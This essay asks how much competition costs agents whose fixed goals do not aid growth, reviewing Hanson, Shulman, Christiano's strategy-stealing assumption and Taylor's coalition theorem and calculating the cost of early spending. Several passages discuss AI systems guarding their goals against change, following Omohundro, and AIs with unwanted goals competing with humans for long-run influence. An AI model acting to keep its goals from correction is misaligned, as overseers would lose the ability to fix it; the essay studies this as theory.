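# How much does competition cost values that do not help their holders grow, if AI can keep goals fixed?

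## Why competition is expected to remove some values

Only some of what people and organisations want helps them grow. A company that puts all its profit into new factories will usually own more factories in thirty years than a company that gives a third of its profit to museums. Several writers on the far future conclude that if competition goes on long enough, it will remove every value that does not help its holder grow. AI adds to this worry because AI systems could copy themselves far faster than people have children. One reply is that an AI system with fixed goals could grow as fast as any rival and use its resources for its own ends once growth is over. The dispute is about how much such an agent would still lose.

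Competition is expected to remove some values through selection, which acts not only on inherited traits but on anything that comes in varieties that grow at different rates. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth, and one grows at 3% a year while the other spends more on things it loves and grows at 2%. The slower group's share of the total falls from 50% to about 27% after a century and to under 1% after five centuries, even if nobody in either group changes their mind. The slower group still gets richer, so its members might not care about their share if resources were unlimited. If resources are finite, they have reason to care, because whatever the faster group takes is no longer available to them.

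A non-adaptive value does not itself help its holder survive, grow or reproduce. In his talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists things that people fear losing to competition: consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak. He compares the situation to a very demanding job that allows only as much holiday as keeps the staff working. He suggests that if competition is harsh enough, consciousness itself might be a kind of holiday, and unconscious workers might replace conscious ones.

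Beren Millidge (2025), in the keynote *When does competition lead to recognisable values?*, describes an extreme version in which AI systems multiply until each has barely enough to keep going, a condition that economists call Malthusian. Whatever goals their makers gave them then lose out, and the survivors are identical maximisers of power and reproduction. Millidge doubts this outcome because plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that offers few separate niches, yet no single super-plankton has replaced the rest. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, so its advantage shrinks (biologists call this frequency-dependent selection). This is decent evidence against a single winner, but weaker evidence that different goals would survive, because the surviving species differ only in their methods and are all still good at making more plankton.

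### Hanson's dream time

The economist Robin Hanson applied this expectation to human history in *This is the Dream Time* (2009). The title refers to Aboriginal Australian belief, in which the events of the dreamtime establish a society's values, symbols and laws. Hanson claims that the present is such a time, a short, rich interval in which people can keep beliefs and values that do not help them grow, with long ages of scarcity before and after it.

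Hanson argues that income cannot keep rising for long on the timescale he considers. If it merely doubled every century, a million years would multiply it by about 10³⁰⁰⁰, and the galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms. Population could still grow to catch up with income. Although richer nations now have fewer children, Hanson notes that some subgroups (he names Hutterites, Hmong and Mormons) grow much faster than their neighbours. Given time, groups like these make up most of the population, and income per person drops to near subsistence, "unless strong central controls prevent it". He expects people in this world to be basically happy, but they will have little to spare, so acting on a mistake or an expensive taste will do them serious harm.

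Hanson expects our distant descendants to resemble our distant ancestors in this respect. Hunting bands also lived close to subsistence, and their behaviour suited their world. They believed many false things, but those beliefs rarely made them much worse off. Modern people, by contrast, live amid what Hanson calls "wildly false beliefs and non-adaptive values that matter". Of the seven reasons he gives, wealth bears most directly on values, because rich people can live long and happily while acting on ideas that would have ruined a forager. He adds that humans seem to have evolved to put more into leisure, charity, morals and patriotism when times are good, because allies and reputation are among the few investments that last until times are bad. By ancestral standards, times have been good throughout the modern era. His examples of the resulting behaviour include small families despite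 great wealth, medicine that does not make people healthier, and schooling that does not make them more productive.

A later essay, *We Moderns Are Status-Drunk* (2021), proposes a further mechanism. Hanson hypothesizes that people evolved to judge their rank by their absolute wealth, which worked while most societies were about equally poor. Nearly everyone in a rich country is now wealthy by the old standard, so on this view they behave somewhat like ancestral leaders, who were more peaceable and cooperative and had a wider circle of moral concern. If this is right, some of the most admired modern values are side effects of prosperity and might fade with it. The hypothesis is speculative because Hanson argues for it from its fit with broad historical trends, which have many other proposed causes.

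The claim that income cannot double every century for a million years is close to arithmetic. It is less certain that population will catch up with income, because fast-growing groups would have to keep their large families over many generations, and everyone else would have to fail, or not try, to coordinate against the outcome. Hanson is still confident about the general direction. On The Not Unreasonable Podcast he called the persistence of competition one of the most robust tools for predicting strange futures. *Tales from the Drift Wars*, by the game designer Frank Lantz, paraphrases conversations in which Hanson's most confident prediction is that descendants will be adapted to their circumstances. Hanson has been more critical of the essay's treatment of the present. In *Dreamtime Drift* (2024) he wrote that he had let the subject of delusions distract him, and had not thought about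 how hard and painful a return to strong selection might be.

The emphasis on delusions also obscures a distinction between false beliefs and non-adaptive values that matters a good deal for fixed goals. Hanson groups the two together and expects competition to remove both. A patient who pays for useless medicine is failing by his own standard and would stop if he knew it was useless. But a patron who pays for a museum because she loves paintings has made no error, and more information need not change her mind. An agent could therefore lose all its delusions and still keep an expensive, non-adaptive love of paintings. Whether it would also keep its resources depends on when it spends them.

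### Wanting a thing for itself and wanting it as a means

Two agents might both save money for different reasons. One wants to build hospitals, which are expensive. It wants money as a means to that end, which makes money an instrumental goal. The other wants more money for its own sake, which makes money a terminal goal.

While both agents are saving, they can have exactly the same wealth, because they take the same jobs, make the same investments and turn down the same luxuries. Selection depends on what agents do and not on why they do it, so it favours neither during this time. Their wealth diverges only when the hospital builder starts to build. If it builds while there are still good investments to make, its wealth falls behind from then on. If it waits until none remain, it spends money on the hospitals but gives up no growth, and the agent that loves money keeps a large balance that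 it cannot use to grow.

Human savers are a poor model for this because people change and often cannot say which of their goals are terminal. In a conversation that Lantz paraphrased, the AI researcher Katja Grace suggests that instrumental values have varied a great deal through history, while core values, such as wanting to experience happiness, have varied little. Hanson answers that people mostly do not know whether they want profits in order to be liked or want to be liked in order to make profits. He seems right about much ordinary motivation. Someone who saves for forty years to build a hospital may come to value the savings for their own sake, and the heirs may never have cared about the hospital.

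The same distinction affects what counts as a value surviving. Competition can reward behaviour that looks like friendship, since allies are useful, and Millidge sees some hope in this. One reader replied under the transcript of Millidge's talk that agents who cooperate only because it pays will betray their allies once it stops paying, and that real friendship has to be an end in itself. On that view, competition could preserve much cooperation and still eliminate friendship. The reader's point is fair, but a real friend who also cooperates shrewdly may compete just as well as a false one.

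### An agent with fixed goals and a rival that only grows

Values can lose ground through selection, when their holders end up with a smaller share of resources, or because their holders come to want something else. Carlsmith, in an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, reads Hanson as saying that competition, chance and economic and technological change have altered human values far more than reasoning has. Carlsmith grants that this observation is important and uncomfortable, though he suspects that Hanson overestimates how appalled the ancient Greeks would be by the present once they had reflected on it. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) expects the values of human descendants to change quickly even without AI.

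A value-stable agent is an agent, or a line of copies and successors, whose terminal goals do not change over time. It may learn, revise its plans and replace every instrumental goal it has, but if it wanted hospitals at the start, it still wants them at the end. No human family or institution is known to have kept its terminal goals fixed over very long periods. The hope is that software could, because a computer can store a goal exactly and check copies of it against one another. Since a value-stable line does not drift by definition, the only remaining threat to its values is selection between lines, and one can ask how large that threat is.

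The agent that competes need not be the one whose values are at stake. In *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith gives the example of a parent who hires a security guard to protect a child. The guard does the labour, the parent's values direct it, and the child is what those values are about. Carlsmith thinks it is clear that human labour will not stay competitive with advanced AI. Human values could still compete, since highly competitive AI systems might work on their behalf.

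The toughest opponent for such an agent is a pure expander, an agent that wants only to grow and take resources. Several writers, including Carlsmith, call it a "locust". A paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, is different because it wants resources for something. Carlsmith imagines locusts reaching a new galaxy and burning it up to travel 1% faster towards the next one. An agent that wanted to turn the galaxy into anything, even paperclips, would hesitate. Nobody has shown that pure expanders will exist, and Carlsmith leaves open how realistic they are. They are useful for comparison because they put all their resources into growth.

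The tax is the fraction by which a set of values ends up with fewer resources than a pure expander that started with the same amount:

tax = 1 − (final resources of the value-stable agent ÷ final resources of the pure expander)

If the pure expander finishes with 100 galaxies and the value-stable agent with 97, the tax is 3%. The definition assumes that both start equal, so a head start does not count for or against anyone's values. Waste that both sides suffer equally does not count either. If two rivals each burn half of what they take in order to move faster, half of everything is lost but the tax is zero. Carlsmith separates such mutual waste from one-sided disadvantages because parties who all dislike the waste have a reason to agree to stop it, whereas a pure expander has none. He also sets aside what AI researchers call an alignment tax, the extra burden of getting an AI system to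 pursue the intended goal at all. The tax defined here comes from the content of the goal, once the agent has it.

Galaxies matter here because nearly all the resources anyone could ever claim lie beyond Earth. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) imagines a wave of colonists spreading outwards, hindered only by nature and one another. Everything behind the wave already has an owner, so colonists can claim new resources only at its edge, where a small advantage in growth could become a lasting advantage in holdings.

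Suppose, then, that a value-stable agent and a pure expander behave alike until nothing unclaimed remains. What does the value-stable agent lose? By construction it loses nothing up to that point, so any tax has to come from some respect in which the two cannot behave alike, or from what happens afterwards. There are eight candidates:

1. Spending early: whatever the agent spends on its own ends during the expansion, it cannot reinvest.
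2. Values that cannot wait: people who are in pain today gain nothing from resources that arrive in a billion years.
3. Slower learning: an agent that guards its goals against change may also adapt more slowly than a rival that guards nothing.
4. Late arrival of stable goals: competition may do much of its work before anyone can build a value-stable agent.
5. Copying errors: each copy, lesson or redesign brings some risk of goal drift, an unintended change in what the agent wants.
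6. Slower travel: at the frontier, the moving edge of settled space, even a slightly slower agent may find that others have arrived first.
7. Defence: an agent that saves resources for later has to hold them against rivals in the meantime.
8. Goals that lose their meaning: by the time the agent can spend freely, the words or concepts in which somebody first wrote its goal may no longer pick out anything definite.

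## The argument that any values can expand first and spend later

In his 2004 essay "The Future of Human Evolution", the philosopher Nick Bostrom feared that competition would crowd out activities that people value. The usual answer is that an agent can postpone these activities, as the hospital builder can put off building until no good investments remain. For this to work, the builder must keep pace with rivals, keep what it gains, and still want hospitals at the end. Between 2008 and 2019, different writers argued for different parts of this answer.

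### Why an agent would protect its goals

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their goals from change. He described goals as utility functions, which give each possible outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of his presentation of the paper, imagines an agent that loves books but acquires the goal of burning them, through a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion. If the agent can foresee this change, it will try to prevent it, because a future of burning books is terrible by the goals it has now.

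The same reasoning makes such an agent careful about improving itself. A better algorithm helps it for the rest of its existence, but does harm for just as long if it subtly alters the agent's goals. Omohundro expects AI systems to study themselves closely before changing anything, and to state explicitly any goals that their makers left implicit in the code. He also expects them to seek space, time, matter and energy, because these help with almost any goal. His account already contains much of the later argument, since it implies that agents with very different goals would keep those goals while gathering the same resources.

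Omohundro allows for exceptions. An agent might have a peculiar goal that refers to its own stored goal, or might delete part of a very long goal to save memory. He credits Carl Shulman with another exception, in which an agent in a conflict may give itself a real desire for revenge, even at a loss to itself, and show this to its rivals so that they leave it alone. His later paper *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that a very poor system might let a marketer pay it to change its goals, and that a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction.

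He considers these cases rare. They may be less rare under hard competition, which produces poverty, defeat and the need to deter enemies. An agent that keeps up with its rivals has little reason to trade away its goals, but one that has fallen behind might have good reason to, so a small early loss could lead to a larger one. Omohundro's argument also concerns what an agent would want, and an agent that wants to keep its goals can still fail to do so.

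### Shulman's Eudaimonians and Locusts

Shulman addressed competition directly in a 2012 blog post. He imagined two neighbouring advanced civilisations that begin to colonise an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians (from the Greek word for flourishing) want to turn star systems into homes for many people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts only expand, and they produce little welfare or even cause misery. Shulman asked how large an advantage the Locusts have. If they are bound to take nearly everything, little can be done. But if the two civilisations split the universe evenly and waste nothing, the result could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had it all.

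He answered that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive. They could expand at nearly top speed until they reached the most distant galaxies available to them, and only then turn their resources to making happy lives. He gave four reasons why they would lose so little this way.

The Eudaimonians' goals would add almost no mass to their spacecraft. Shulman assumes that the fastest colonists are von Neumann probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from the material they find. Each probe already has to carry an AI system, star maps and a large library of technology. Instructions about what to do after the expansion would add very little to that library, which is itself a small part of the probe's mass, so he suggests that the probe might lose only a trillionth of its speed. The instructions could be shorter if they told the probe to obey orders sent later, behind the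 frontier, instead of describing a happy life. But the Eudaimonians would then depend on the probes still obeying when the orders arrive, and on nobody forging the orders.

The race would also end, because space is expanding and more distant galaxies recede faster. Probes can reach galaxies only out to some billions of light years, so a small difference in speed would have a limited effect. If probes could keep reaching unclaimed resources forever, any speed disadvantage would eventually be ruinous, because the faster probes would surround the slower ones and take nearly everything beyond them.

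Shulman's next reason is that computers can resist mutation far better than animals can. Software can be checked against spare copies and repaired, so he expects meaningful changes to be many orders of magnitude rarer than in living things, where reproduction introduces errors in every generation.

The last reason concerns what Hanson calls burning the cosmic commons, which means using up vast resources for tiny gains in speed. Colonists might dismantle whole solar systems to build rockets with a very small chance of catching the frontier, or take apart clusters of galaxies to build telescopes and send advice that makes the leading probes very slightly faster. Shulman accepts that the Eudaimonians would do some of this at first, because it would give them more resources to eventually turn into worthwhile lives. But as space fills up, fewer places are left to colonise, so extra speed is worth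 less. The Eudaimonians would cut back well before the end and would have no reason to burn the last places they reached. If the Locusts kept burning theirs, the Eudaimonians could even finish with more usable resources, which would make the tax negative.

These are rough physical guesses, and Shulman does not derive them in detail. The claim about weight seems the safest, since any probe that can build a factory must carry far more information than it takes to store a goal. But that claim covers only the weight of storing the goal. If the goal also changes how a probe acts during the race, for example by making it refuse to harm someone in its way, the disadvantage could be much larger than that from the added weight.

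None of the four reasons depends on the Eudaimonians being good. A civilisation that wanted to make paperclips or torture people could follow the same plan. One reader asked who would win if the Eudaimonians faced people who wanted to convert all matter directly into the greatest possible pleasure. By Shulman's reasoning, neither side would have much advantage, because both would expand first and pursue their goals later.

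Hanson granted the main point in the comments, that a party controlling a large fraction of the initial frontier can control a large fraction of whatever remains unburned. But he said the party must compete as hard as everyone else and wait to use its settlements until they have fallen too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He noted that his own paper on the frontier already discussed colonists who make this switch, but he thought the switch required a great deal of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

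This answers the worry about human weakness well. The question becomes whether anyone can build a machine that waits for billions of years and then stops waiting. Hanson's other condition still applies, because patience does not help a party that never had much of the frontier.

Another reader doubted that anyone would bother to give probes a happy purpose, since the builders would get nothing from it and simple replicators would be easier to make. Shulman replied that the first launches would require mobilising huge resources, and that it is hard to rally people around a machine that only replicates. Probes with a purpose could offer their backers defence, information or other things they value. This disagreement matters for how common pure expanders would be at the start, and Shulman's view seems more plausible to me.

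### Why selection might favour patience

Shulman's two civilisations already plan billions of years ahead, but the AI researcher Paul Christiano made a more general argument in his 2013 essay *Why might the future be good?* He argues that anyone who cares about the future, for whatever reason, has a motive to survive, gather resources and defend them. He therefore thinks that the many people who expect long competition to strip away empathy and leave only self-interest misunderstand how selection works. Suppose an altruist wants to fill the universe with happy people and an egoist wants to fill it with copies of himself. The altruist will expand too, or join with others to stop the egoist from expanding unchecked, and use her share to make people happy later.

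Christiano calls agents who choose in this way consequentialists, meaning that they work backwards from a result they want to the actions likely to produce it. The term implies no particular moral theory. If people manage to build such agents, he expects selection not to favor any of their values over others.

History does not look like this, and Christiano offers two explanations. First, animals plan only over short distances and times, so evolution had to give them direct urges to do whatever made them multiply. Similarly, he thinks, human organisations that value expansion for its own sake expand aggressively, while others struggle to expand as a means without compromising their values. Second, humans do not pass on their values reliably. Children have values of their own, and a charitable foundation has to hire new staff, who gradually pull its aims back towards those of the general population.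 Machine intelligence could change this if one generation could set the values of the next directly.

Both explanations are plausible, but they leave Christiano's claim without historical support. Every competitor so far has been the kind he excludes, so his claim is a prediction about agents that nobody has yet observed competing over long periods.

Selection would still favour patience. Patient investors end up with more wealth, people who care about the future may have more children to influence it, and people who care about government in a hundred years will use their political influence differently from people who want to win today. Christiano concludes that, if selection works efficiently, the people with the most influence in a thousand years will be those who care today about what happens then, and preferences about one's own near future will mostly die out.

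This narrows the claim that almost any values can survive. A person who mainly wants a pleasant life for the next fifty years will reasonably spend her money on that, and her values will lose influence even if she never changes her mind. Christiano accepts this but is still optimistic because he thinks people's preferences about the distant future are mostly altruistic, though he admits that he bases this largely on academics and intellectuals. He guesses that, by his own values, a mixture of humanity's long-term interests might be worse by a factor of 10 but probably not by a factor of 1,000. That guess is about how good the winning values are, which is separate from the tax. People whose values face no tax could still dislike most of what their rivals do with their shares.

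### Copying a rival's strategy

Christiano (2019) named the central idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He assumes that for any strategy an AI with unwanted goals could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures about as much flexible influence, meaning influence that its holder can later use for any purpose.

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. Suppose the second player in noughts and crosses had a strategy that always won. The first player could put a cross anywhere and then follow that strategy as if she were the second player, since an extra cross never hurts. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists. Competition over the future does not have such turns, and Christiano's assumption draws instead on a result by Jessica Taylor.

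Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* describes a game in which each player chooses an action and receives a share of a fixed total of 1. The shares depend on everyone's actions and may also depend on some fact about the world that nobody knows. The game is symmetric, meaning that if two players swap actions, they also swap shares.

Imagine 100 equally large groups in such a game. Ninety-nine have the same values and one is a rival. The rival picks the cleverest policy it can find, which may include random choices. Each of the 99 groups adopts the same policy and makes its own random choices independently. The groups now differ only in name, so by symmetry each has the same expected share, s. The shares add up to 1:

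100 × s = 1, so s = 1/100

The 99 groups together can therefore expect 99/100 of the total, whatever the unknown fact is. They do not need to know whether the rival's policy is good, because if it is bad, they all do equally badly. More generally, Taylor proves that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the total. With k = 2, the result applies to a value-stable agent and a pure expander that start equal. The value-stable agent can copy the expander and expect half, so the tax is zero.

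The proof is short because the game leaves out most of what could go wrong. The game assumes that a group's goals cannot affect its results, so the proof does not apply if guarding a goal slows learning, or if one side can make threats that the other side's values forbid. The game also divides a fixed total, so it cannot represent a war that destroys half of everything. The 99 groups have to know the rival's policy and be able to carry it out. Taylor points out that in the real world the best way to gain resources depends on an agent's location and surroundings. A group would therefore have to copy the rival's way of turning a situation into a plan, and she says it is not obvious how to do this.

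A larger coalition also cannot always get a share proportional to its size. Suppose that five players have two coins each, and each names either red or blue. Everyone in the larger colour group then pays one coin to each player in the smaller group (if all five name the same colour, nothing happens). Two of the players form a team and agree to name different colours. If the other three all name the same colour, they finish with three of the ten coins. Their best reply is to split two against one, which leaves them with five. So 60% of the players can get only 50% of the coins, even if they know exactly what the team will do. Taylor's theorem guarantees them only this half, because three players cannot divide into whole teams of two.

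Small coalitions have no useful guarantee. In another of Taylor's games, everyone picks a number, say from 1 to 1,000, and only those who pick the most popular number share the prize. A majority that secretly agrees on a random number can expect at least 99.9% of the total. An agent with 5% of the world's resources might therefore face no tax, because it does as well as a rival with 5%, even though a coalition of everyone else takes nearly everything from both.

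In the comments on Christiano's post, the computer engineer Wei Dai objected that humans might gain as much flexible influence as their rivals and still fail to get what they want, for example if time matters. He also doubted that humans could always understand a rival's subtler strategies well enough to copy them. Christiano had suggested that AI systems might gain a one-time advantage by caring more about the long term. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time advantage could deprive humans of much of the universe's potential value, if on reflection they would also have wanted to care more about the long term.

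Christiano explained that he had made the assumption for the sake of argument, and he agreed that the research goal of making it true deserved a better name. He added that it could fail if people handed their resources to an AI system with the wrong goals because doing so seemed like a good idea at the time. The assumption is best read as a standard for measuring particular disadvantages. Taylor's theorem shows that copying is enough when the contest is symmetric, but it does not show that the contest over the future is symmetric.

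### Six premises

The whole argument depends on the following premises. Each can fail partially, in which case an agent may lose only part of its share.

1. An agent can fix its terminal goals and pass them on unchanged to its copies and successors. Omohundro supplies the motive, and Shulman supplies a method in error correction. Christiano's 2013 essay also relies on this premise, although he conceded to a reader that human values could change in important ways before anyone builds such agents.

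2. Fixing goals is cheap. An agent that guards its goals must grow, learn and travel almost as fast as one that does not. Shulman defends this for the weight of a probe's instructions. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption needs it much more broadly, because a rival's strategy is of little use to an agent that cannot carry it out equally well.

3. Spending can wait. Shulman, Hanson and Christiano all rely on this, and Hanson's demand for self-control concerns whether the agent will in fact wait. Wei Dai's point about time is different, since even a perfectly patient agent loses something if what it wants is worth less later.

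4. Growth ends. Shulman relies on the limited size of the reachable universe, and Taylor's game simply ends when the players divide the total. Without an end, or at least a steep fall in returns, an agent that always preferred growing to spending would never spend anything.

5. The agent can hold its gains while it waits and while it spends. Shulman told a reader that the great distances between stars would help defenders. He granted that the needs of defence could interfere with very slow plans, such as drawing energy from a star system over trillions of years, but thought that a settler could at least use its resources quickly. Christiano needs this premise too, since influence that others can take away is worth little later, and Carlsmith regards failures of strategy-stealing as a deeper threat to good values than mutual waste.

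6. The goal still means something at the end. Shulman relies on this whether the probes carry a full description of what to make or only an instruction to obey later orders, because they must still be able to tell what counts as a happy life or a genuine order. Omohundro's expectation that agents will make their goals explicit helps only if the explicit version still fits a world that its authors could not foresee.

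## How to calculate what early spending costs

The hospital builder keeps pace with its rivals only if it builds nothing until growth is over. If it cannot wait that long and runs a clinic during the expansion, it loses both the money it spends on the clinic and the returns that money would have earned. The size of those lost returns depends mainly on whether the clinic stays the same size or grows with the builder's wealth.

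A useful unit of growth is the e-folding, which is growth by a factor of e, about 2.718. Three e-foldings multiply wealth by about 20, ten by about 22,000, and thirty by about ten trillion. If the builder spends £1 with three e-foldings still to come, it will be about £20 poorer at the end.

A pure expander that starts with wealth W and grows at rate g has an income of gW in its first year. It reinvests all its income, so after T years it has grown by N = gT e-foldings and owns W × e^N. The builder also starts with W and can earn the same return.

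### A share of income, a share of wealth or a fixed amount

The builder might spend a constant share of its income, c, on the clinic. It reinvests the rest, so it grows at (1 − c)g instead of g. After N e-foldings of the rival's growth:

builder's holdings ÷ rival's holdings = e^((1 − c)N) ÷ e^N = e^(−cN)

If a group spends 10% of its income through ten e-foldings of growth, while a rival that started with equal wealth reinvests everything, the group ends with e^(−1), or 37%, of what the rival has, so the tax is 63%. The tax does not depend on the growth rate, so it is the same whether the ten e-foldings take a decade or a millennium.

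It might instead spend a constant share of its wealth each year, r, as some charitable endowments do. It then grows at g − r, and after T years:

builder's holdings ÷ rival's holdings = e^(−rT)

Here the tax depends on the number of years, T. Faster growth covers the same N e-foldings in fewer years, which shrinks the tax. While the growth rate g stays constant, spending a fraction r of wealth each year is the same as spending a share r/g of income. When growth speeds up, 0.1% of wealth a year becomes a smaller share of income, so the two policies are no longer equivalent.

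The cheapest policy is usually to spend a fixed amount each year, B, however rich the builder becomes. Imagine that the builder puts aside a fund of B/g at the start. The fund earns exactly B a year, which pays for the clinic forever, and the fund itself never grows. The rest of the builder's wealth, W − B/g, grows at full speed with no bills to pay. Compared with the rival, the builder ends with:

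1 − B/(gW) + (B/(gW)) × e^(−N)

The last term is the original fund, which is negligible after a long race. Since gW is the builder's starting income, the tax is the share of starting income that the clinic takes. A clinic that takes 5% of starting income costs the builder 5% of the final holdings whether the race lasts ten e-foldings or a thousand, as if the builder had paid once at the start.

This works only if the clinic takes less than the whole starting income. If the clinic takes all of the income, the builder never grows, and if it takes more, the builder sells assets to pay the bills until it has none left. If the builder opens the same clinic three e-foldings later, when it is 20 times richer, the tax falls from 5% to about 0.25%.

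Real commitments may fall in between, because a clinic with a fixed bill can expand. If the bill starts at 5% of the builder's income and grows at half the rate of the rival's wealth, the tax doubles from 5% to 10%. If the builder has promised its patients care whose bill grows as fast as the rival's wealth, the builder goes bankrupt after 20 e-foldings of that wealth.

In all these cases, the builder ends up with e^(−S) times the rival's holdings, where S is the share of income the builder spends, added up over the e-foldings of the race. A constant 5% share over 30 e-foldings gives S = 1.5, which leaves the builder with 22% of what the rival has. A fixed bill that starts at 5% of income falls below 2% of income after one e-folding and below 0.3% after three, so S never rises above about 0.05.

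### From today's energy use to the Sun's whole output

Energy gives a rough idea of how long such a race could be. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at more than 600 exajoules, an average of about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts. The International Astronomical Union's *Resolution B3 on recommended nominal conversion constants* (2015) gives the Sun's output as 3.828 × 10²⁶ watts. Growing from the 2025 supply to the Sun's full output would multiply energy use by about 20 trillion, which takes about 30.6 e-foldings.

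| What the builder spends during the race | Share of the rival's holdings it keeps | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of income | 97% | 3% |
| 1% of income | 74% | 26% |
| 5% of income | 22% | 78% |
| 10% of income | about 5% | about 95% |
| A fixed amount equal to 5% of starting income | 95% | 5% |

The tax is 78% if the builder spends 5% of its income throughout, but 5% if it spends a fixed amount equal to 5% of its starting income, even though its initial spending is the same in both cases. To keep the tax below 10%, a builder that spends a constant share of its income could spend at most about a third of 1%.

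Errors in the energy figures hardly affect these results, because the number of e-foldings depends on the logarithm of the ratio. The think tank Ember's foreword to the Energy Institute's review estimates that two-thirds of the world's energy supply is lost as heat. Counting only the useful third lengthens the race from 30.6 to 31.7 e-foldings, and a builder that spends 1% of its income then keeps 73% instead of 74%. If the two agents could capture only a tenth of the Sun's output, the builder would keep 75%.

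The other assumptions matter more. The example measures wealth in energy and assumes that both agents always earn the same rate of return on reinvested income, however large they grow. It also assumes that neither agent steals from the other or suffers a disaster. It treats the clinic as returning nothing, although a clinic that keeps useful workers healthy would return part of what was spent on it. In reality, good sites and materials would probably run short well before the Sun's output did, which would slow growth.

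The calculation also assumes that both agents draw on one supply and that growth stops for both when it runs out. Suppose they share the Sun and the builder spends 1% of its income. The rival ends with about 58% of the Sun's output and the builder with about 42%. If a treaty reserved half the output for each, the builder would still get its half, but about 0.3 e-foldings late. At a growth rate of 1.7% a year, that is a delay of about 18 years over 1,800 years of growth. Slow growth therefore reduces the builder's share of the final resources only if others can take what it has not yet reached.

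### Small annual costs over a long race

The total loss from early spending depends on the length of the race as well as the annual rate, so a small annual rate can mislead when quoted alone. Spending 0.1% of wealth a year makes a negligible difference over ten years. But the Energy Institute reports that energy supply grew by 1.7% in 2025, and at that rate, reaching the Sun's whole output takes about 1,800 years. Spending 0.1% a year for that long leaves the builder with 16% of the rival's holdings.

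| Growth rate | Length of the race | Share kept when spending 0.1% of wealth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3% a year | about 2,400 years | 9% |
| 1.7% a year | about 1,800 years | 16% |
| 10% a year | about 320 years | 73% |
| Doubling every year | about 44 years | 96% |

The 1.3% in the table comes from the International Energy Agency, which reports in *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* that world energy demand rose by 8 exajoules. Two credible estimates of growth in the same year give answers of 9% and 16%. Neither answer is a forecast, because nobody expects one year's growth rate to last two thousand years.

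If AI makes growth much faster, costs that accrue each year matter much less, because the race takes fewer years. Spending a constant share of income costs the same as before, because the race still has 30.6 e-foldings. To interpret a cost of "0.1%", one therefore needs to know whether it is 0.1% of wealth a year or 0.1% of income, and how long the race lasts.

### Why growth has to end

If growth never ended, any constant difference in growth rates would push the tax toward 100%. A builder that spends 1% of its income has 74% as much as its rival after 30.6 e-foldings, 37% after 100 and 5% after 300. Hanson's imaginary economy, which doubles every century for a million years, would go through about 6,900 e-foldings, leaving the builder with less than one part in 10³⁰ of its rival's holdings. Only spending that shrinks fast enough relative to income, such as the fixed bill, avoids this.

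Growth on that scale is impossible, as Hanson pointed out, so the shortage of resources that makes rivals compete also limits how much the slower one can lose. This limit rises slowly as resources increase. If exponential growth could continue through 100 billion Sun-like stars, the race would lengthen from 30.6 to about 56 e-foldings, and a builder spending 1% of its income would still keep 57%. But growth across such distances depends on how fast probes can travel, so it needs a different calculation.

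The cost of early spending also depends on how growth ends. Suppose good investments become so scarce that the last e-folding of growth takes 1,000 years. An agent that spends 0.1% of its wealth a year would spend everything it earned in that time and fall to 37% of its earlier position relative to the rival. An agent that spends a constant 1% of its income would lose only about another 1%.

An agent that saves everything also has to know when to stop saving. If the builder starts spending all its income because it thinks growth is over, but its rival grows by one more e-folding, the builder's share falls to 37% of the rival's. That mistake reduces its share more than spending 1% of income throughout the race to the Sun's output would. If the builder waits too long, it keeps up with the rival, but its hospitals open later. A patient agent would therefore do better to wait until growth has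 clearly ended, unless delay does serious harm.

Spending late also buys far more for the same final loss relative to the rival. Suppose the builder spends 10% of its income during only three of the 30.6 e-foldings. It ends up with 74% as much as the rival whether these are the first three or the last three, but waiting for the last three gives it about a trillion times as much to spend on hospitals.

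### Which investors survive

Blume and Easley (2006) study a similar contest between investors in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* In their model, consumers differ in their tastes, patience and beliefs about an uncertain future. Blume and Easley prove that in any Pareto optimal allocation, meaning one where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, only a consumer's beliefs and discount factor determine whether it survives or vanishes. The discount factor measures patience as the weight a consumer gives to satisfaction in the next period relative to this one. A consumer vanishes if its consumption shrinks towards zero over time.

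The theorem applies to complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible future event, because competition in such markets leads to Pareto-optimal allocations. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, give a formula for a simple case in which events are as independent as coin tosses:

survival index = log(discount factor) − error in beliefs

Relative entropy measures the error in a trader's beliefs. It is zero when the beliefs are correct and rises as the trader's probabilities move away from the true ones. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes.

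One common kind of trader, whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its consumption, consumes a constant fraction 1 − β of its wealth in each period, where β is its discount factor and a higher β means more patience. Suppose two such traders start with equal wealth and hold the same beliefs, but one has a discount factor of 0.99 and the other 0.98. After 100 periods, the less patient trader has 36% as much wealth as the other.

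False beliefs cost wealth in a similar way. If a trader thinks that a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time, the error in its beliefs is about 0.02 per toss. After 100 tosses, the trader typically has about 13% of the wealth of an equally patient rival who knows the truth. It loses because it sells claims on outcomes it thinks are unlikely but that tend to happen, such as long sequences with equal numbers of heads and tails. It could still win if it were more patient, with a discount factor more than about 2% higher than its rival's.

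These results support the claim in *Why might the future be good?* that patient investors eventually accumulate much of the wealth, but they show that investors also need accurate beliefs. This is encouraging for an agent with unusual goals, since apart from its patience, its preferences don't affect its survival. But the results show less about which goals are safe than they may seem to, because the simple case has only one good to consume. Traders can disagree about when to consume it, but not about whether to buy paintings or factories. The less patient trader above also vanishes only over an endless future. If trading stopped after 100 periods, it would still have 36% of its rival's wealth.

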